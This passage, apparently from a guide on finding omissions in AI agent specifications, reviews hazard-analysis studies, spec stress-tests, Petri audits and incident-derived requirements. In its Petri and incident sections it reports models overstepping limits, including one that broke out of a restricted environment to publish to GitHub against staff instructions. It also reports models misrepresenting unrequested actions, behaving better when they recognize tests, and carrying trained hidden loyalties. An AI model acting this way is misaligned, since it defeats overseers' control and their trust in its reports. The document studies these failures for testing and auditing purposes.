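Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, used an early version of ChatGPT to analyze the hazards of a water heater. They described the heater's parts, how these were connected, and a dangerous event, such as water leaving the tank at more than 90°C. Then they asked 78 questions, each combining a command with one of STPA's standard phrases. For example, they asked whether the water could get too hot if the controller switched the heater on too early. They marked every word of the answers as correct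 and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

Of the 78 answers, 64% contained something useful, but only about 35% of the words were useful. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest of the three heater versions to 36% for the most complex, which was still a very simple machine. One ChatGPT answer included the false claim that the valve letting water into the tank had no effect on the temperature, although cold water would cool the tank. Diemert and Weber found that even wrong explanations sometimes gave them new ideas, but their scores didn't count this benefit.

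The experiment tested ChatGPT's judgment more than its ability to discover dangerous events, because the researchers supplied both the events and the questions. They also told ChatGPT that there were no other dangerous events. Without that sentence, ChatGPT had suggested others, such as water freezing in the tank. Excluding these suggestions made the answers easier to mark, but an auditor looking for omissions would want them.

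Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT with human experts on two systems, automatic emergency braking in cars and a system that adjusts customers' electricity use to prevent shortages. Experts had already published STPA results for both. The researchers tried three ways of working:

- They named the system and the method once, and ChatGPT did the whole analysis.
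- They prompted each step separately but didn't examine the answers.
- They examined each answer and used their own knowledge to write the next question.

The single request missed some of the unsafe control actions that the experts had identified. The other two arrangements produced all of them and some new ones, and the third produced the most. Experts were correcting ChatGPT throughout, so that result doesn't show how much ChatGPT contributed. ChatGPT may also have seen the published analyses in training.

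Qi and colleagues then compared three prompts on 38 control actions from the electricity system. One was a plain question, one added general advice such as "you are a safety expert", and one listed the parts of an unsafe control action that STPA requires. The share of correct answers was 9 percentage points higher with the STPA prompt than with the plain question, and 6 points higher than with the general advice. The STPA prompt produced about as many correct unsafe control actions as the plain question, but 1.5 fewer per command than the general advice. The researchers describe its output as more conservative and less comprehensive than the output from the general advice.

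An auditor would probably prefer the general advice, because the STPA prompt produced about 57 fewer correct unsafe control actions over 38 commands. Each of these could have helped the auditor find a missing requirement.

Later studies of models working alone were no more encouraging. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to follow up on their own earlier outputs, a serious weakness in STPA, where each step builds on the one before. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports that only 19% to 37% of model-written scenarios were semantically valid. The models also favored procedural safeguards. At the shop, a model might suggest that staff check the cards when it would be safer not to let the agent choose a card at all.

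### A structure supplied by people

In Raeisdanaei and colleagues' framework, people carry out the first two steps of STPA and a model helps with the other two. The model, GPT-4o in their experiment, receives the losses, the hazards, a picture of the control structure and some examples. It then writes as many unsafe control actions or loss scenarios as the engineer requests. The engineer removes bad ones and adds any that are missing.

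The researchers asked the model for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft's wheel brakes, an example from the *STPA Handbook*. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of the loss scenarios (98%) to be correct and useful. They judged each item separately, without a list of the unsafe control actions that a full analysis should contain, so the 78% doesn't show how many the model missed.

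The 98% also overstates how useful the scenarios were. The researchers had included some hazards from the handbook's other examples, such as a satellite that can't collect scientific data. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 concerned these unrelated hazards, and the annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful. One was a satellite communication error, which is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes.

A second experiment had an answer key, the handbook's links between hazards and losses for five systems. The model judged whether each of 75 pairs of hazards and losses belonged together. It found every link in the handbook. Its precision ranged from 50% to 100%, and some of the apparent false alarms looked like real links missing from the handbook. For example, the handbook doesn't link unnecessary radiation exposure of a nonpatient to physical injury of a patient or nonpatient. The handbook is public, so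 GPT-4o may have learned some of the answers in training. Checking links is also a judging task, and models tend to be better at judging than at listing.

Repeating the search can improve recall. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) describes an automated STPA procedure that searches for each element several times, validates the results and combines them by voting. According to its theoretical analysis, the chance of an omission falls exponentially with the number of searches. If a model misses an item 40% of the time, five independent searches would all miss it only about 1% of the time. But searches by the same model are seldom independent. If they never cover who owns the card, all five will miss that hazard.

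### Three thousand cases from the car industry

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a much larger set of real analyses. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, engineers describe how a malfunction could hurt somebody, then rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the driving situation occurs, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. A lookup table converts these ratings into a risk class. The lowest class, QM, calls only for ordinary quality management, while classes A to D call for increasingly strict safety measures.

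SAFARI contains 3,000 cases that certified engineers wrote in workshops for industrial projects. Two engineers reviewed each case again for the benchmark, and a senior engineer settled their disagreements. Every case concerns the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speeds and nearby traffic vary. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each received three solved examples and then analyzed 1,000 test cases. A judge model compared their descriptions with the engineers', and its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs.

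The models were good at identifying who was at risk, scoring between 0.96 and 1.00 when they answered without writing out their reasoning first. This was fairly easy because the input names the type of traffic participant. They did much worse at describing how the malfunction would lead to an accident in the given situation, where the best score was 0.20, or about 1.8 on the judge's original scale from 1 to 5. In one example, the engineers described a car that accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 meters ahead. The model wrote about a straight road and left out the distance. The low score may be partly unfair, since the scenario as Wu and colleagues print it doesn't mention a hill.

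The risk ratings were also weak. The table gives the macro-F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which counts rare classes as much as common ones. Wu and colleagues wrote a few simple rules, such as rating any collision with a pedestrian as highly severe. They compared these rules with 18 configurations, all nine models with and without written reasoning.

| Rating | Best model | Simple rules | Configurations that the rules beat |
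|---|---|---|---|
| How often the situation occurs | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| How easily people can avoid harm | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| Risk class | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 at predicting the risk class, 0.261, and chose the right class in 41.5% of cases. A Qwen model chose the right class in 53.3% of cases but had a lower macro-F1 because it did worse on the rarer classes.

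Some of these mistakes would lead directly to omissions. If a model puts a dangerous case in class QM, the engineers may write no special safety requirement for it. The models did this to 14.9% of the cases that belonged in classes A to C without written reasoning, and to 41.0% with it. In other cases, the models were too cautious. In one, a pedestrian was crossing 33 meters ahead of a car that was already slowing down, and the model chose class D where the engineers had chosen B.

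Every input in SAFARI states both the malfunction and the resulting hazard to the vehicle, so it doesn't test whether a model can discover an unforeseen hazard. The equivalent at the shop would be to tell the model that the agent may send money to the wrong card, then ask who would lose money and how serious the loss would be. SAFARI's results still suggest that the manager shouldn't let a model decide which hazards are too minor to need a rule, at least without checking newer models on her own cases.

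### Analyzing the analysis tool

A tool that performs hazard analysis can cause harm, for example by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) therefore applied STPA to the class of tools that use models for safety analysis, an approach they call meta-STPA. The controllers include the language model, the programs that check its output, and the engineer on call. Their commands include generating a list of hazards, reporting disagreement between models, and distributing the report.

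The analysis led to eight principles, and the researchers tied each one to a specific part of their own tool's code:

| Hazard | Principle | Where the tool enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| A call to the model leaves no record | Log every call | Log file |
| Nobody can reproduce a run | Record its inputs and settings | Run record, a file saved with each analysis |
| The model's version changes unnoticed | Record the exact version | Run record |
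| Logs keep sensitive text | Store only a hash, a short code computed from the text | Log settings |
| The tool's governing principles change unnoticed | Record a hash of them | Run record |
| A vote between models miscounts findings that differ only in wording | Match findings by meaning | Matching program |
| A report goes out although it failed its checks | Hold the report back | Export step |
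| Somebody tampers with the system description to steer the analysis | Treat the description as data, never as instructions | Input handling |

The export step blocks the PDF and email versions of a report until all errors are gone or the engineer gives a written reason for overriding the block. The engineer can always read and repair the plain version. An automatic test confirms that the code for each principle exists, but not that the code prevents the hazard.

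Another 21 principles govern how the model writes the analysis. They require it to cover every command, give each requirement a measurable condition and state what it may have missed. Programs check some of these points afterward and reject vague words such as "adequate".

Tetteh and colleagues tested whether models would arrive at the same principles by analyzing the tool's description. A program searched the output for keywords for each principle. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight principles in the table and 18 of the other 21, while two older OpenAI models covered three of the eight and 12 of the 21. The researchers conclude that the eight principles follow from the tool's design. But the prompt contained all 29 principles, and seven of the eight specify which unsafe control action to report, so the Claude models may largely have repeated their instructions.

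Runs without the principles are better evidence. In those runs, the two older models covered an average of 4.7 of the eight, compared with 3.0 when the prompt included all 29 principles. So models can suggest such hazards without being told about them, although the tool's description mentions some of the safeguards. An earlier result, in which coverage rose with stronger principles, disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

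In another experiment, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented citations or skipped types of unsafe control action. Adding the 21 writing principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general set of principles for a helpful and harmless assistant made almost no difference, and neither did adding the eight principles in the table. This shows that specific instructions improve a model's behavior on the points they cover. The researchers wrote the scoring rules themselves, and no safety engineers scored the same outputs independently.

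Most of these measures protect the record of an analysis rather than its coverage, so an analysis that leaves out an important loss could still pass every check.

### Who should set the structure

The tool does guard against one kind of omission. For every command in the control structure, a program creates a slot for each of STPA's four types of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why that type doesn't apply, so it can't skip the question of whether an account freeze might last too long.

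But in an automatic run, the model also writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure, and a command missing from the structure gets no slots. The researchers had five models analyze an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o's analyses averaged 45 slots per system and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 183. At four slots per command, GPT-4o listed about 11 commands and Sonnet about 46 from the same descriptions. Without a reference analysis, nobody can tell how many commands GPT-4o missed or how many of Sonnet's were unnecessary.

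Slots can also lead a model to invent requirements. When Claude Opus 4.8 analyzed the tool itself, it filled all 156 slots with unsafe control actions and marked none as inapplicable, though some probably didn't apply.

Having people set the structure avoids this dependence on the model, but the analysis will then miss whatever they leave out. Even if the model fills in every slot for refunds and freezes, the analysis will still omit the loss of privacy that the manager left out. Carlucci and colleagues used a model to suggest loss scenarios for each unsafe control action. They warn that its help can skew which scenarios people consider, and they treat the resulting list as candidates that may be incomplete.

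Reviewing a control structure that a language model has drafted may not be enough to correct it. *The impact of LLM-generated models on novice domain modelers* (2026) reports on students who received a language model's draft of a domain model and then made their own. On average, they kept 85% of the correct classes in the draft and 67% of the incorrect ones. Experienced engineers might be more critical, and a domain model isn't a control structure, but the result suggests that errors in a draft can persist in later versions.

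Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives a mathematical account of this influence. A person who reads the model's analysis first may think only in its categories, spend most of the time checking what is there, and doubt any hazard that the model didn't list. Managers may also allow less time because the draft appeared so quickly. Suppose a person alone would find 85% of the safety issues and the model alone 65%. Siddique multiplies four factors for these effects, 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, which leaves the reviewer with about 10% of the usual ability to find what the model missed. Together they find

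0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

of the issues, fewer than the person alone. If the person works first and the model then looks for gaps, the result is

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90

where the two factors of 0.7 allow for the person rejecting some good suggestions and for the model following the person's framing.

Siddique chose these values as illustrations and didn't measure them. The second formula can only add to the person's 85%, so having the person work first can never look harmful. The first arrangement also improves with a better model. By Siddique's formula, it would match the person alone if the model found about 84% of the issues. (The paper gives 74%, but the formula doesn't produce that figure.) Some current models may reach 84% on well-documented systems.

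On balance, the evidence favors having people set the structure and models fill it in. Models did better with step-by-step guidance than with a single request, and the commands they chose varied widely when they drew the structure themselves. This support is modest because most of the experiments used now-outdated models and none measured how many real hazards each arrangement missed.

The manager can still use a model to check her structure. She could write down her losses and commands first, then have a model that hasn't seen them list its own from the tool descriptions and contracts. She can then investigate any loss or command that appears only in the model's list, such as a loss of privacy. This won't reveal a hazard that both she and the model miss, and a model similar to the one that wrote the draft may well miss the same things.

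To settle the question, researchers would have to give comparable teams the same system and the same amount of time. Some teams would work alone, some would set the structure and have a model fill it in, and others would start from a model's structure. Siddique calls for controlled studies of this kind. Researchers would also need a way to count misses, so they could choose a system with accidents that the teams and models don't know about, as in the earlier test on a reactor design. They would then count how many of these accidents each analysis had anticipated and how many unnecessary requirements it produced.

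## Finding gaps by testing behavior

Hazard analysis covers only the dangers that a person or a model thinks of in advance. Running the agent can also reveal behavior that nobody expected, such as a refund sent to a customer's brother. Whether testing reveals such behavior depends largely on where the test situations come from.

### Tests written from a specification's own statements

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested 16 models from six developers against three published documents: OpenAI's Model Spec (46 statements), Anthropic's constitution (49) and the rules Google published for an earlier dialogue agent called Sparrow (23). They handled one statement at a time:

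1. GPT-4.1 reads the statement and proposes situations in which it matters. For "be rationally optimistic", one situation is a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement.
2. GPT-4.1 turns the situations into prompts, and a judge model's ratings guide the next round of prompts.
3. The researchers keep 20 prompts per statement and check a small sample by hand.
4. The model under test answers each prompt, and a judge model decides whether the answer adheres to the statement.

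This produced 2,360 prompts. The main measure, three-way consistency, is the share of a model's answers that its developer's judge model rates as compliant with that developer's document. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. The researchers chose prompts that would produce both compliant and noncompliant answers, so these figures don't measure how often the models comply in ordinary use.

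They also can't show whether a statement is missing. If OpenAI had deleted one of its 46 statements, the procedure would have produced 900 prompts for the Model Spec instead of 920. For the shop's draft, the procedure would produce 60 prompts about R1 to R3 and none about freezing accounts. One of the 60 might mention a brother's card, but the judge would compare the answer only with R1 and pass it.

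Such tests can expose a badly worded statement if someone reads the failures. The Model Spec required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When a prompt described an emergency, several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them as noncompliant. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the wording was at fault.

Testers can miss statements even when they try to cover every one. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) examined the August 2026 version of the Model Spec and found 279 of OpenAI's clause markers. They then used a coding agent to mark another 126 statements that prescribe behavior. By their count, a tester who used only OpenAI's markers would miss 31% of the statements.

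### Requests that set two values against each other

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, took their starting point from outside the specification. Earlier research had produced a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, a much finer division than any specification makes. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from this list, about 3% of all possible pairs, and proceeded as follows:

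1. A model writes a user request that brings the two values into conflict, and two variants in which the user clearly favors one of them. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, without caveats.
2. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answer the request.
3. Claude 4 Opus describes a range of possible answers for each value, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it), and a model places each of the twelve answers on that scale.
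4. A program calculates how much the answers differ.
5. Judge models compare the answers of OpenAI's models with the Model Spec, and the researchers read selected cases.

Three models wrote the requests, more than 410,000 in all, and the researchers based their main results on a varied subset of over 300,000. For a request *x* and a group of models *M*, let *r*ᵢ(*v*) be the score of model *i* on value *v*. The disagreement score is

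*D*(*x*, *M*) = max over *v* in {*v*₁, *v*₂} of SD{*r*ᵢ(*v*) : *i* in *M*}

where SD is the standard deviation. The program calculates the spread of the scores for each value and keeps the larger one. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which is possible only if at least two models are 3 or more points apart.

More than 220,000 requests produced a significant difference between at least one pair of models, and over 70,000 divided most of the models. To test whether disagreement indicates a fault in the specification, the researchers drew 1,000 requests from each of three groups and checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three judge models voted on each answer, and an "ambiguous" verdict counted as a failure.

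| Requests | All five models comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from all requests | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most to the paper's argument. If the specification is clear and five models give very different answers, at least one answer should be acceptable. If none is, the specification may have made compliance impossible. In another comparison, all five models failed on 0.7% of the requests with the lowest disagreement and 9.7% of those with the highest.

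The rates depend heavily on the judges, who agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42). If one judge's objection had counted as a failure, all five models would have failed on 49.4% of the high-disagreement requests. The models and that version of the Model Spec are also out of date, so OpenAI may have closed some of the gaps.

### The gaps behind the disagreements

The researchers found several kinds of fault when they read the cases:

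- *Two statements conflict.* The Model Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions, and also to avoid helping with dangerous requests. For some requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, the section on forbidden content didn't list the danger, so nothing settled which statement applied.
- *A term is vague.* The specification required an objective point of view. When a user asked about charging different prices in rich and poor regions, one model stressed fairness and another the market. The judges faulted both for taking sides.
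- *A boundary is unclear.* A parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while another held that the omissions made it inaccurate.
- *The specification is silent.* A user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defense. All of OpenAI's models refused, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect himself. Every answer complied, although some were much more useful.

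The last kind is closest to an omission. A model can violate a specification only if the specification contains a relevant statement, so the rise in violations links disagreement to conflicting and vague statements rather than missing ones. Requests on which models disagreed but all complied are therefore also worth examining for missing statements. These made up 17.9% of the 26,295 requests in the table's third group, so there may be about 4,700 of them, but nobody has established how many call for a new rule.

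### A refund to a brother's card

The manager could run a small version of this test. She might list 12 things that matter to the shop and its customers, including quick service, fraud prevention and privacy, and have a model write a request for each of the 66 pairs. For quick service and fraud prevention, the model might write a request from a customer who has a valid claim but has closed her card and wants the money put on her brother's. The manager could then give R1 to R4 and this request to four models.

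| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick service | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2.50 |
| Fraud prevention | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2.06 |

Models A and B pay the brother, while C and D refuse and pass the case to a person. The disagreement score is 2.50, well above the threshold. The manager looks for the rule that decides the case and finds that none of the four rules mentions cards.

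Now suppose all four models pay. They score 5, 5, 6 and 5 on quick service and 1, 1, 0 and 1 on fraud prevention. Both standard deviations are 0.43, so the program doesn't flag the request. The draft still has the same omission, but the models happen to fill it in the same way.

The test requests also depend on which values the manager lists. Requests that pair privacy with quick service might include one from a man asking for his former wife's new address, a case she missed in her hazard analysis. If she leaves privacy off this list too, she will probably get no such request.

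### When agreement and disagreement mislead

Models from different companies often behave alike. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a post by a researcher at OpenAI, notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models behave similarly despite their different specifications. One exception was that ChatGPT was willing to roast a short, balding computer science professor, as the Model Spec allows. This informal observation suggests that a gap in one company's specification would cause no disagreement between the models on many ordinary requests.

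The stress test produced a case of misleading agreement. All of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, so the disagreement score was low. The judges found that the refusals broke the Model Spec's rule on presenting views from any point of an opinion spectrum. If the Model Spec had lacked that rule, the procedure would not have flagged the case.

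Disagreement between models doesn't prove that something is missing either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may also differ because of their training data and methods. Xie and colleagues add that outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used to train a given model, so two models may have learned from different versions.

Developers also leave some decisions to the model on purpose. OpenAI says the Model Spec lists considerations to weigh in gray areas rather than claiming that one mechanical rule can decide them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticizes Anthropic's approach at the time for letting the AI decide how to balance competing principles. Two Claude models that balanced them differently could both have been acting within what the document allowed. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles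 are underspecified, the people and programs that rank answers during training have to use their own discretion to decide what the specification leaves open. For each disagreement, the manager has to ask whether the shop cares which answer a customer gets, since differences such as the wording of two polite refusals don't need a rule.

An auditor looking for conflicts between statements can avoid these problems by checking the text directly. Xie and colleagues split the Model Spec into 405 rules and grouped those about related behavior. They then had Claude Opus 5 look for pairs of rules that no single response could satisfy. For each pair, the model had to describe a concrete situation and explain why the surrounding text didn't resolve the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. When the model didn't have to do either, it reported 221 conflicts, of which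 only three were real.

In one confirmed conflict, a user asks the model to add comments to a faulty program and to return only the code. One rule forbids changes that the user didn't request, and another requires code that runs. The specification has no rule on which takes priority. But this check compares two existing rules, so it would find nothing on a subject that the specification never mentions.

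### Coverage maps

Engineers who test computer chips and self-driving vehicles can't try every situation, so they use coverage maps like the one Foretellix proposed for OpenAI's models. They list the dimensions along which situations differ, choose a few values for each, and run tests in every cell of the grid.

A small map for the refund agent might have three dimensions:

| Dimension | Values |
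|---|---|
| Source of the instruction | The manager's rules, the customer's message, text in an attached document |
| Reversibility of the action | Easy to undo, hard to undo |
| Stage of the conversation | Beginning, middle, end |

This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 cells. In one of them, a customer at the end of a long conversation attaches a courier's letter containing an instruction for the agent to pay out at once. A test writer working from R1 to R4 would have had little reason to invent that situation.

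Each cell needs several conversations, because an agent doesn't behave the same way every time. The earlier formula for reading outputs gives 29 conversations per cell for a mistake that occurs in one of every ten conversations, or 522 for the whole map. A fourth dimension with four values, such as the customer's mood, would raise the number of cells to 72 and the number of conversations to 2,088. Testers can save effort by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Twelve well-chosen cells cover every pair even on the larger map, but they leave out most combinations of three or four values.

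None of the dimensions concerns the card. The manager could fill all 18 cells, see no failures and still have no test of a refund to a stranger. If one simulated customer in 200 named somebody else's card, two or three of the 522 conversations would include such a request, but the judge would have no instruction in the rubrics to object. Adding a dimension for whether the card belongs to the person who paid would double the cells to 36, and half of the tests would then involve somebody else's card.

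The map can help somewhat with dimensions that nobody listed if testers also record what the agent did. A program could record the recipient, amount and time of every payment, even if no rule mentions them. When the manager sorts the payments by recipient, three refunds to strangers will stand out. She still has to decide to record the recipient, but that takes less foresight than predicting the fraud.

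### Open-ended auditing with Petri

Anthropic released Petri, Bloom's companion tool, in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of a situation or behavior to explore. An auditor model plays the users and simulates the tools, adapting to what the model under test does. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores each transcript on traits such as deception and picks out the most worrying transcripts for people to read.

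Anthropic first ran Petri with 111 seeds on 14 models. In some runs, the model under test worked as an agent at a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing during a routine task. Several models tried to report it to outsiders, more often when their instructions gave them more autonomy and less often when the company's leaders weren't involved. Some even tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean.

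Petri didn't discover the basic scenario, which Anthropic had already described in an earlier system card, but the harmless cases are the kind of finding that can lead to a new requirement. A specification that only requires an agent to act ethically doesn't define when the agent may send company documents to a journalist. Anthropic considers such reporting generally inappropriate for current systems, partly because they often misunderstand the limited information they have.

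Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds on subjects such as collusion between agents, and private information that could clear someone of blame. In the new tests, Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody requested and then misrepresented them when asked. Two auditor models each ran all 181 seeds on every model tested, producing 362 transcripts per model.

The update also shows why a passing result can mislead. Models sometimes recognize a test and behave better, so Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic. As a result, the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested fell by a median of 47%. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic attributes this to the opportunities becoming less obvious, so that some models missed them. Those models may have passed without facing the decision the test was meant to examine.

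People still choose what Petri explores. Anthropic advises seed writers to brainstorm widely, talk to colleagues and draw on real incidents, and says that 111 scenarios are too few to explore many edge cases. The manager could use a vaguer seed, such as "play a customer who wants something that the shop's rules don't mention". By default, the judge scores traits such as deception and flattery but not refunds to strangers, so she should also have it list every action that no rule covers. Anthropic says the third version of Petri has an add-on that runs tests with a system's real instructions and surrounding software. She could use it to test the actual refund agent instead of a bare model.

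*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure what such audits miss. The researchers trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty, that the models don't disclose when asked. The measure of success is the share of these behaviors that an audit uncovers. This resembles a test with seeded omissions, but an auditor who uncovers a behavior still has to work out whether the specification should forbid it.

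### Requirements from incidents

Some omissions become apparent only after the system is in use. An incident report is good evidence that a situation can occur. The auditor then has to find out whether the specification lacked a rule for it, the tests lacked a case, or the system failed even though both existed.

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The Model Spec already opposed such behavior, as Ahmed and colleagues note, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation specifically for it.

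Experience with deployed models can also lead to new rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's October 2025 update to the Model Spec added guidance on users who show signs of delusion or mania, and a section on respecting their real-world ties. Problems with earlier models probably contributed to these additions. OpenAI lists public reports of failures among the main reasons it updates the spec, along with ambiguities that come up in testing, changes in policy, and new products. It added rules for autonomous agents and for users under 18 as its products expanded.

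The July 2026 report on OpenAI's long-running model describes an incident in which staff told the model to post the results of a programming benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The benchmark's own instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the restricted environment that blocked outside access, then published its work on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen and used the method.

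This case belongs in the cell of a coverage map where the instruction comes from the task material, the action is hard to undo, and the task has been running for a long time. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so the length of the task may have mattered. A test suite that covered only pairs of conditions might never have combined all three.

OpenAI paused access and used this and similar failures to write new evaluations. It reports that models which did better on these evaluations also behaved more safely in use, but gives no figures. It then replayed some of the earlier situations with a new monitoring system, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be minor. A replay mostly tests for failures someone has already seen, so it is weaker evidence about new ones.

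Anyone who derives a requirement from an incident has to decide how general to make it. "Never submit benchmark results to GitHub" would prevent only a repeat of the incident. "Never take any action outside the company's network" would prevent much more, but it would be an invented requirement because it would also forbid useful work. Testing neighboring cells on the map can help set the boundary. If the shop has paid one thief who named a second card, the manager can test other cards, bank accounts and gift vouchers before wording the rule.

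She can find gaps before they cause a serious loss. OpenAI discovered its problems during limited, monitored use, and some of the events it later recorded did no harm. In one, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The shop could similarly start with a few refunds a day, hold each payment until an employee approves it, and log every case that no rule covers.

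Incident reports depend on somebody noticing the harm. The shop will probably hear about a refund that went to a thief, because the person who paid will ask for her money. A customer whose account the agent wrongly froze may shop elsewhere without complaining, so the manager should also look for customers who stopped ordering after a freeze.

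## Estimating how many requirements are still missing

Reviews, hazard analysis and tests reveal omissions a few at a time, so the manager has to decide when to stop looking. She can't count the requirements still missing, but she can estimate their number from how many planted omissions her auditors find, how much two auditors' findings overlap, or how much wrong behavior the draft still allows.

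### Removing requirements on purpose

Suppose the draft has grown to 70 rules. The manager removes 20 of them and gives the remaining 50 to auditors who have never seen the full version. They find 8 of the 20 seeded omissions, along with 6 real ones. Let *S* be the number of seeded omissions, *s* the number of those that the auditors find, and *r* the number of real omissions they find. Then

recall = *s*/*S* = 8/20 = 0.4

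real omissions = *r* ÷ (*s*/*S*) = 6/0.4 = 15

The auditors have found 6 of an estimated 15 real omissions, so 9 remain.

Twenty seeds give only a rough estimate of recall. An auditor whose true recall is anywhere from about 22% to 61% could plausibly find 8 of 20, which gives a range of 10 to 27 real omissions. Chance also affects how many real omissions the auditors find, so the true range is wider.

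The estimate also assumes that removed requirements are as easy to find as real omissions. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces this method to Harlan Mills, who proposed planting faults in software before testing it. The paper also cites an objection by Musa and colleagues that planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones. If the auditors' recall for real omissions were 20% instead of 40%, their 6 finds would imply 30 omissions, with 24 still missing.

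The objection probably applies even more strongly to requirements, because somebody once thought of every rule that the manager removes, while everyone who worked on the draft overlooked the real omissions. A removed rule may also leave traces elsewhere in the text, as researchers found when they deleted facts from clinical notes. The manager could choose seeds that people overlooked at first, such as the rules on strangers' cards and on second refunds after a timeout. These are probably harder to find than R2, but somebody eventually found them, so the estimate may still be too low.

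### Comparing two auditors

Capture-recapture needs no planted omissions. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second group. If the second group includes half of the marked animals, it probably contains about half of the population.

Two auditors who search the same draft separately can use the same reasoning. One finds *n*₁ = 12 omissions, the other finds *n*₂ = 9, and *m* = 6 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's 12, so her recall is about 0.5, and her 9 finds should be about half of the total:

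*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 9 / 6 = 18

Between them the auditors know of 12 + 9 − 6 = 15 omissions, so about 3 remain. Statisticians call this formula the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. It gives no answer when the lists have nothing in common, and it can be inaccurate when the numbers are small. Chapman's correction reduces both problems:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1 = 13 × 10/7 − 1 = 17.6

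Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues (2026), in *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap*, give the usual formula for its variance:

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / [(*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)] = 13 × 10 × 6 × 3 / (49 × 8) = 6.0

The standard deviation is therefore about 2.4, and the 95% interval runs from 12.8 to 22.4. The auditors already know of 15 omissions, so the interval is consistent with zero to seven more.

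Even this interval may be too narrow, because the formula works poorly when the overlap is small. In one of Sangnawakij and colleagues' examples, two Cambodian newspapers reported 106 and 64 suicides in a year, with only 12 in common. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 534, with an interval from 300 to 769. The researchers prefer a bootstrap, which simulates the two lists thousands of times and records how much the estimate varies. Their bootstrap gave an interval from 360 to 941.

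The manager also shouldn't repair the draft between the two searches, because both auditors must search for the same omissions. She has to match findings that differ only in wording, such as "refund only to the original card" and "never pay a stranger". If she fails to match two of the six common findings, the overlap drops to 4 and the estimate rises from 18 to 27. Invented requirements distort the estimate too. If 3 of the first auditor's 12 findings were invented and the second auditor reported none of them, the correct estimate would be 9 × 9/6 = 13.5.

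### Accuracy in software inspections

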